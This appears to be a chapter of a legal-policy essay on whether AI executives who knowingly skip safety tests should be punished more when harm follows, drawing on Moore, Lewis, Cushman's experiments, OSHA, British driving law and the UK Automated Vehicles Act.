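The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the usual reasons for punishing failed attempts less than successful ones. Sanford Kadish, a criminal law scholar, thought that the *harm doctrine*, his name for making punishment depend on whether harm occurs, had no rational justification when applied to reckless people either. Alexander and Ferzan, who would judge recklessness only by whether the risk was justified, build a theory of crime on this view. They argue that people deserve punishment only for their choices, since only choices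 are within their control. On their theory, Ames is no guiltier than Burke, whatever the plotters did.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code grades most attempts as severely as the completed crime, except for the gravest crimes, such as murder. But it punishes recklessness more severely when harm results. A reckless killing carries up to ten years in prison, and reckless endangerment up to one.

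A single prison sentence for everyone who takes the same risk is hard to choose. Suppose 1,000 executives skip the test before releasing a model, and one of the releases kills a million people. Giving each executive 20 years would mean long imprisonment for 999 people who hurt nobody, while giving each one year would mean the same short term for the executive whose model killed a million people. Most people would find five years harsh for the 999 and far too light for the other executive.

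### The case for counting the harm

The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that a culpable choice is enough for someone to deserve punishment, but that causing harm makes the wrong more serious and the deserved punishment greater. He bases this partly on how guilty people feel. A driver who kills a child by speeding feels much guiltier than one who sped down the same road and got home safely, and Moore thinks the first driver is right to feel that way.

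Moore also thinks the argument about control would mean that nobody deserves anything, because luck affects people's choices as well as the results. Ames, for example, might have caught flu that week and left the decision to a more cautious deputy. If luck in results can't affect what people deserve, Moore sees no reason why luck in choices should.

One answer is that the two kinds of luck differ because only one affects how Ames acts. If she had been ill, she would not have cancelled the test, but the plotters' success changed nothing about how she acted. This seems a good reply to Moore's argument about luck, though it doesn't explain away the guilt of the driver who kills.

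Moore's view is also easier to accept for drivers than for Ames. The speeding driver's own car hits the child, whereas Ames's model leads to deaths only because strangers decide to commit murder and have the laboratory skill to do it. It is strange for her sentence to depend on their skill. The argument for counting harm is stronger if a company's own autonomous agent disables a hospital.

### Lewis's penal lottery

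The philosopher David Lewis looked for a way to justify the law's harsher punishment of successful crimes without claiming that successful criminals are guiltier. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), two men, Dee and Dum, each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill, but only Dee hits. Lewis argues that they are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and that the law has equal reason to deter them, because nobody who attempts murder makes a separate choice about whether to succeed.

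Lewis considers whether success might be evidence of a more determined attempt. A similar argument about AI would be that a disaster is evidence of a bigger risk. Suppose half of all untested releases have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster and the other half have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a disaster follows, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the release came from the more dangerous half. But the disaster is evidence of how dangerous the model was, not of what the chief executive knew. Lewis objects that courts should look at all the evidence of what an offender did, not treat one unreliable piece as conclusive. If older criminals tended to be more determined, he points out, nobody would think it fair to punish people in proportion to their age.

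Lewis then imagines a *penal lottery*. Everyone convicted of attempting murder draws a straw, and anyone who draws a short one is put to death. Someone who exposed the victim to an 80 per cent risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. (Armies have done something like this to mutinous regiments, by executing one soldier in ten.)

He changes the lottery one step at a time and claims that no step makes it less just:

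1. The convicted person draws a straw at the gallows.
2. An official draws the straws secretly before the trial.
3. The official announces the result before the trial.
4. The winners get a short prison sentence, so that everyone still takes the trial seriously.
5. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment.

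In the last step, criminals whose victims die get the severe penalty and the others get a short sentence, which is what the law already does. In this sense Ames and Burke receive the same punishment, a short sentence plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of a long one. Ames is no guiltier than Burke and gets the long sentence only because of losing the lottery.

The last version of the lottery has a practical advantage over the first, because the court doesn't have to measure the risk to decide how many short straws to use. The result of the crime determines the punishment, so the criminal's odds automatically match the victim's. That would be useful for AI models, whose risks nobody can measure well, although prosecutors would still have to prove that Burke had knowingly exposed people to some risk.

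The lottery's odds don't depend on how many people were in danger. An executive who takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people faces the same odds as one who takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one. The defence also works only if the winners are convicted. Under a purely outcome-based law, Burke would never stand trial, so no court would find that she had done anything wrong.

Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* course notes (2019) record an objection from a student. If all that matters is that everyone faces the same lottery, the state could reverse the penalties and give the heavier one to offenders who failed. Lewis had accepted the reversal in a footnote for cases where the victim's risk was exactly one half. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the reversed lottery would give the long sentence to 999 of every 1,000 offenders, so the punishment would no longer match the risk. But most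 people would probably find a reversed lottery outrageous even at equal odds, which suggests they want Ames to serve longer because of her victims.

Lewis was not convinced by his own defence. He thought both the penal lottery and the present practice were probably unjust, but admitted he could not explain why.

### How people judge harm and intention

In *Crime and punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested how much results affect people's moral judgements. The paper starts with two friends who drive home drunk in the snow. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a young girl, and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison.

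For the first three experiments, 1,120 volunteers on a website read short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Each volunteer read eight stories with different settings and answered the same kind of question about each on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained in the first two experiments.

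| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The volunteers therefore seem to have judged wrongness almost entirely by what Jenny believed and wanted, as Alexander and Ferzan would, but they also considered results when judging blame and punishment. Even for punishment, her belief and desire together mattered more than three times as much as the result.

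In the third experiment, the partner was always burned, but sometimes by a piece of metal that had nothing to do with Jenny. Volunteers blamed and punished her less in those cases than they had when nobody was burned. Cushman checked this with a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. Among 400 people, 19.5 per cent wanted no prison time when the rival lived and 34.5 per cent when the hazelnuts killed him. In a second sample of 200, the figures were 16 and 45 per cent.

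Cushman calls this *blame blocking*. When harm occurs, people look for whoever caused it, and if it was someone other than the defendant, they may not go on to consider what the defendant was trying to do. Jurors might therefore be more lenient towards Burke if her trial took place just after Ames's model had killed fifty people than if there had been no attack. But the poppy seed result comes from a single pair of stories, and Cushman thought it needed testing with others.

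The experiments are only a rough guide to how people would judge reckless developers. The characters either believed that harm would follow or didn't, and none of them took a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each story also involved only one victim. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) points out that people can also infer an offender's state of mind from the outcome, which may affect real trials. Jurors might conclude that Ames had known more than Burke, even if the two had written identical diaries.

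None of this settles whether people are right to count results. Lewis compares punishing to satisfy the public with shedding blood to calm angry gods, which may be prudent, but that doesn't make it just. Legislators still have to take public feeling seriously, because people might lose faith in a law that punished fifty deaths no more severely than a missed test.

### An American crime that requires a death

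An employer who wilfully breaks a federal safety standard in the United States commits a crime under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 only if an employee dies as a result. Even then, the maximum sentence is six months in jail, which makes the crime a minor misdemeanour, according to Uhlmann (2018). If a factory owner knowingly removes the guard from a press and the press crushes a worker's arm, the owner faces only a civil penalty under the Act. *Senate Hearing 110-895* includes a complaint that improperly importing an exotic bird can lead to two years in prison.

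Prosecutions over workers' deaths are extremely rare, with only 144 since 1970, according to figures from the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. By 2015, more than 390,000 workers had died on the job since 1970 (Atlantic Training, 2015). About 5,000 more have died from injuries each year since, which brings the total to around 445,000, or roughly 3,000 deaths for each prosecution.

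That ratio exaggerates the failure, because most of these deaths did not involve a wilful breach. In 2022, for example, 38 per cent were road collisions, according to ASSP's *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the U.S* (2024). A fairer comparison comes from the Senate hearing, where a speaker said that officials had investigated 10,000 deaths in five years and that ten prosecutions had followed, which is still only one for every thousand deaths investigated.

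The low maximum sentence is partly to blame. Uhlmann argues that prosecutors save their limited time for crimes that Congress has made felonies. By 2015, defendants in the 88 cases brought had served a total of 100 months in jail, just over a month per case. Federal environmental prosecutions, many of which do not require any injury, led to 155 years of jail time in 2014 alone.

The law also applies to few individuals. Only an "employer" can commit the offence, so the managers who run a dangerous site day to day often escape liability, according to 2009 testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. When nobody has died, federal prosecutors look for another crime, such as obstruction, lying to officials or pollution, as EHS Today's *OSHA Steps Up Prosecution of Safety Violations* describes. Mines come under a separate law that makes a wilful breach a crime even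 if nobody is hurt, which allowed prosecutors to convict Don Blankenship.

The proposed *Protecting America's Workers Act* would make it a felony to knowingly break a safety rule if the breach causes death or serious injury, and would extend the penalties to company officers and directors. This would fix the low maximum penalty, but prosecutors would still have to wait until someone was hurt. Removing that condition might not be enough to bring earlier prosecutions, since Australian prosecutors rarely use their conduct-based offence unless someone has been injured or killed.

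### British driving law

Dangerous driving in Britain carries up to two years in prison if nobody is hurt, up to five if someone is seriously injured, and up to life if someone dies. When someone dies, the prosecutor must show that the driving was dangerous and helped to cause the death, but doesn't have to show that the driver foresaw it.

The gap has widened. Parliament raised the maximum for causing death by dangerous driving to ten years in 1993, 14 in 2004 and life in 2022, while the maximum for dangerous driving alone stayed at two years. Bereaved families had campaigned for longer sentences, and dangerous driving that kills no one leaves no such families. Similarly, an AI disaster would probably lead to a much longer sentence for causing deaths but little change for skipping a test.

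Driving without insurance, a procedural breach, normally leads to a fine, but causing a death while uninsured carries up to two years in prison. Michael Hughes was driving faultlessly but without insurance when another driver, who had taken heroin, veered across the road into him and died. In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that Hughes was not guilty of causing the death, because the prosecutor had to prove that some fault in his driving contributed to it, not just that he was on the road uninsured.

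Ames could try a similar defence. If the plotters used her model only to translate their e-mails, the fifty deaths had nothing to do with the test she skipped, and it would be unfair to increase her sentence because of them.

### Hidden safety information about self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 may contain the closest existing model for an AI offence. A company must get official authorisation before its cars can drive themselves on public roads. It commits a crime if it withholds safety-relevant information or gives safety-relevant information that is false or misleading. The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison, rising to 14 if the offence is aggravated by a death or serious injury. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet applied these provisions.

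Suppose a company hides tests showing that its cars often fail to detect cyclists when the sun is low. The company has committed the basic offence even if an inspector finds the tests before anyone is hurt. The offence is aggravated if one of the cars hits a cyclist at sunset.

The Law Commission, which proposed the offence, wanted the aggravated version to apply only if the accident was the type that the false or missing information concerned, so a crash caused by a burst tyre would not count. Prosecutors would not have to prove that honest disclosure would have prevented the accident. Proving this could be very difficult, because nobody can be sure what the regulator would have done.

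This would work well against the executive who concealed her employee's demonstration that a model would help make a pathogen if the request was written as a story. If a group later used the model to make a pathogen and attacked people with it, the harm would be the kind that the hidden information concerned. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the regulator would have blocked the release. If the same model instead disabled a hospital's computers, only the basic offence would apply.

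### How large the gap should be

The laws differ greatly in how much a death increases the punishment. Italy's article 437, the workplace offence on which the country based its new AI crime, has one of the smaller increases.

| Offence | Maximum if nobody is hurt | Maximum if someone dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilfully breaking a US workplace safety standard | No crime | 6 months |
| Driving without insurance in Britain | Fine | 2 years |
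| Careless driving in Britain | Fine | 5 years |
| Hiding safety information about self-driving cars in the UK | 2 years | 14 years |
| Dangerous driving in Britain | 2 years | Life |
| Omitting workplace safety equipment in Italy | 5 years | 10 years |

When disasters are rare, an extra penalty for causing one hardly affects deterrence. In the earlier example, adding a 20-year sentence for causing a disaster would raise the expected penalty for skipping the test only from about 110 days to about 111. Legislators should therefore set the basic penalty high enough to deter by itself, and base any extra penalty mainly on what someone deserves for causing deaths.

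People who accept Moore's view will want a large gap, and those who accept Alexander and Ferzan's will want none. A moderate gap is a reasonable compromise, partly because a very large one suggests to prosecutors that cases without victims are trivial. The figures for self-driving cars seem about right for a developer who knowingly skips a test or hides a result. The gap for careless driving is much harder to defend, because a moment's inattention can bring either a fine or five years in prison.

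Legislators could also add a heavier penalty for mass death, such as life imprisonment if more than 50 people die. The fifty-first death would then greatly increase the sentence. That is arbitrary, but less so than in an outcome-based offence of causing a catastrophe, where the fifty-first death would determine whether there was a crime at all.

### Whether the defendant must have foreseen the harm

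A harm aggravator with no mental element can apply to deaths that the defendant had no reason to expect. Suppose a company trains a very large model to forecast the weather. The model exceeds the computing threshold for a compulsory test for biological weapons capabilities, but the chief executive thinks the test is pointless and knowingly skips it. To every expert's surprise, the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, and a group uses it to kill fifty people. Under such an aggravator, the chief executive faces 14 years because of those deaths.

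Under a general rule of German law, an offender receives a heavier penalty for causing a particular result only if they were at least negligent about that result. The weather company's chief executive would probably face only the basic penalty, while Ames would probably face the heavier one because she had a clear warning from the previous model's results.

Requiring recklessness about the deaths would protect defendants further, but it would make the aggravated offence very similar to manslaughter, and prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving what the executive knew. Negligence seems a better requirement. The prosecutor must already prove that the defendant knowingly broke the rule, so nobody would get the longer sentence for carelessness alone.

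Deaths may also occur long after the first trial. In *Diaz v. United States* (1912), a court in the Philippines, then under American rule, had convicted a man of assault before his victim died. Prosecutors then charged him with homicide, and the US Supreme Court held that he was not being tried twice for the same offence, because the homicide was not complete at the time of the first trial. An AI law should make clear that the same rule applies to its harm aggravator. Otherwise, prosecutors who discovered a skipped test might delay the case to see whether anyone died.

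### The four endings

The table compares three laws under which the chief executive who cancelled the test might face trial. Under the first, there is no crime unless harm results. The second has the same penalty whether or not harm results, set between the low and high figures. The third has a basic offence that is aggravated if harm results, with the same sentences as the offence of hiding information about self-driving cars. The table assumes that the prosecutor can prove causation and the mental element.

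| Ending | Crime only if someone dies | Same penalty whatever happens | Basic offence with a harm aggravator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Nothing happens | No crime | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years |
| 2. Police stop the plot | No crime | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years |
| 3. Fifty die | Up to 14 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 14 years |
| 4. A million die | Up to 14 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 14 years |
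| A worse attack leaves no working courts | No trial | Up to 5 years, if the trial came first | Up to 2 years, if the trial came first |

In the second ending, the chief executive gets the lower sentence because an informer or an alert detective helped stop the plot. A judge could still sentence her near the top of the two-year range, since the plot is good evidence that the danger was real. If two years seemed too short given how close the plot came to succeeding, prosecutors would need to charge her with the separate offence of recklessly risking a catastrophe, which depends on the risk she took rather than on whether the police stopped the plot in time.

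Ending 4 is a problem for the view that punishment should increase in proportion to harm. A million deaths are 20,000 times as many as fifty, but even a life sentence is only a few times longer than 14 years. An extra sentencing step for mass death would reflect the difference in harm, but the added punishment would be far from proportionate.

After an attack much worse than the one in ending 4, there might be nobody left to apply the aggravator. Moore would presumably say that the chief executive deserved more punishment than anyone in history, but she would receive none. Lewis's lottery would also fail, because the state could not impose the heavier penalty on the one person who had lost. Only executives like Burke, whose releases had hurt nobody, would ever be punished.

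A basic offence could still help prevent such an attack, but a trial over the fatal release might come too late. A jury convicted Blankenship more than five years after the explosion at Upper Big Branch, and plotters might need only months to make a pathogen. Prosecutors would have a better chance of intervening in time if the developer had skipped the test for an earlier model. A conviction over that model could put the chief executive in prison, or persuade her successor to run the test, before the company released the later model.
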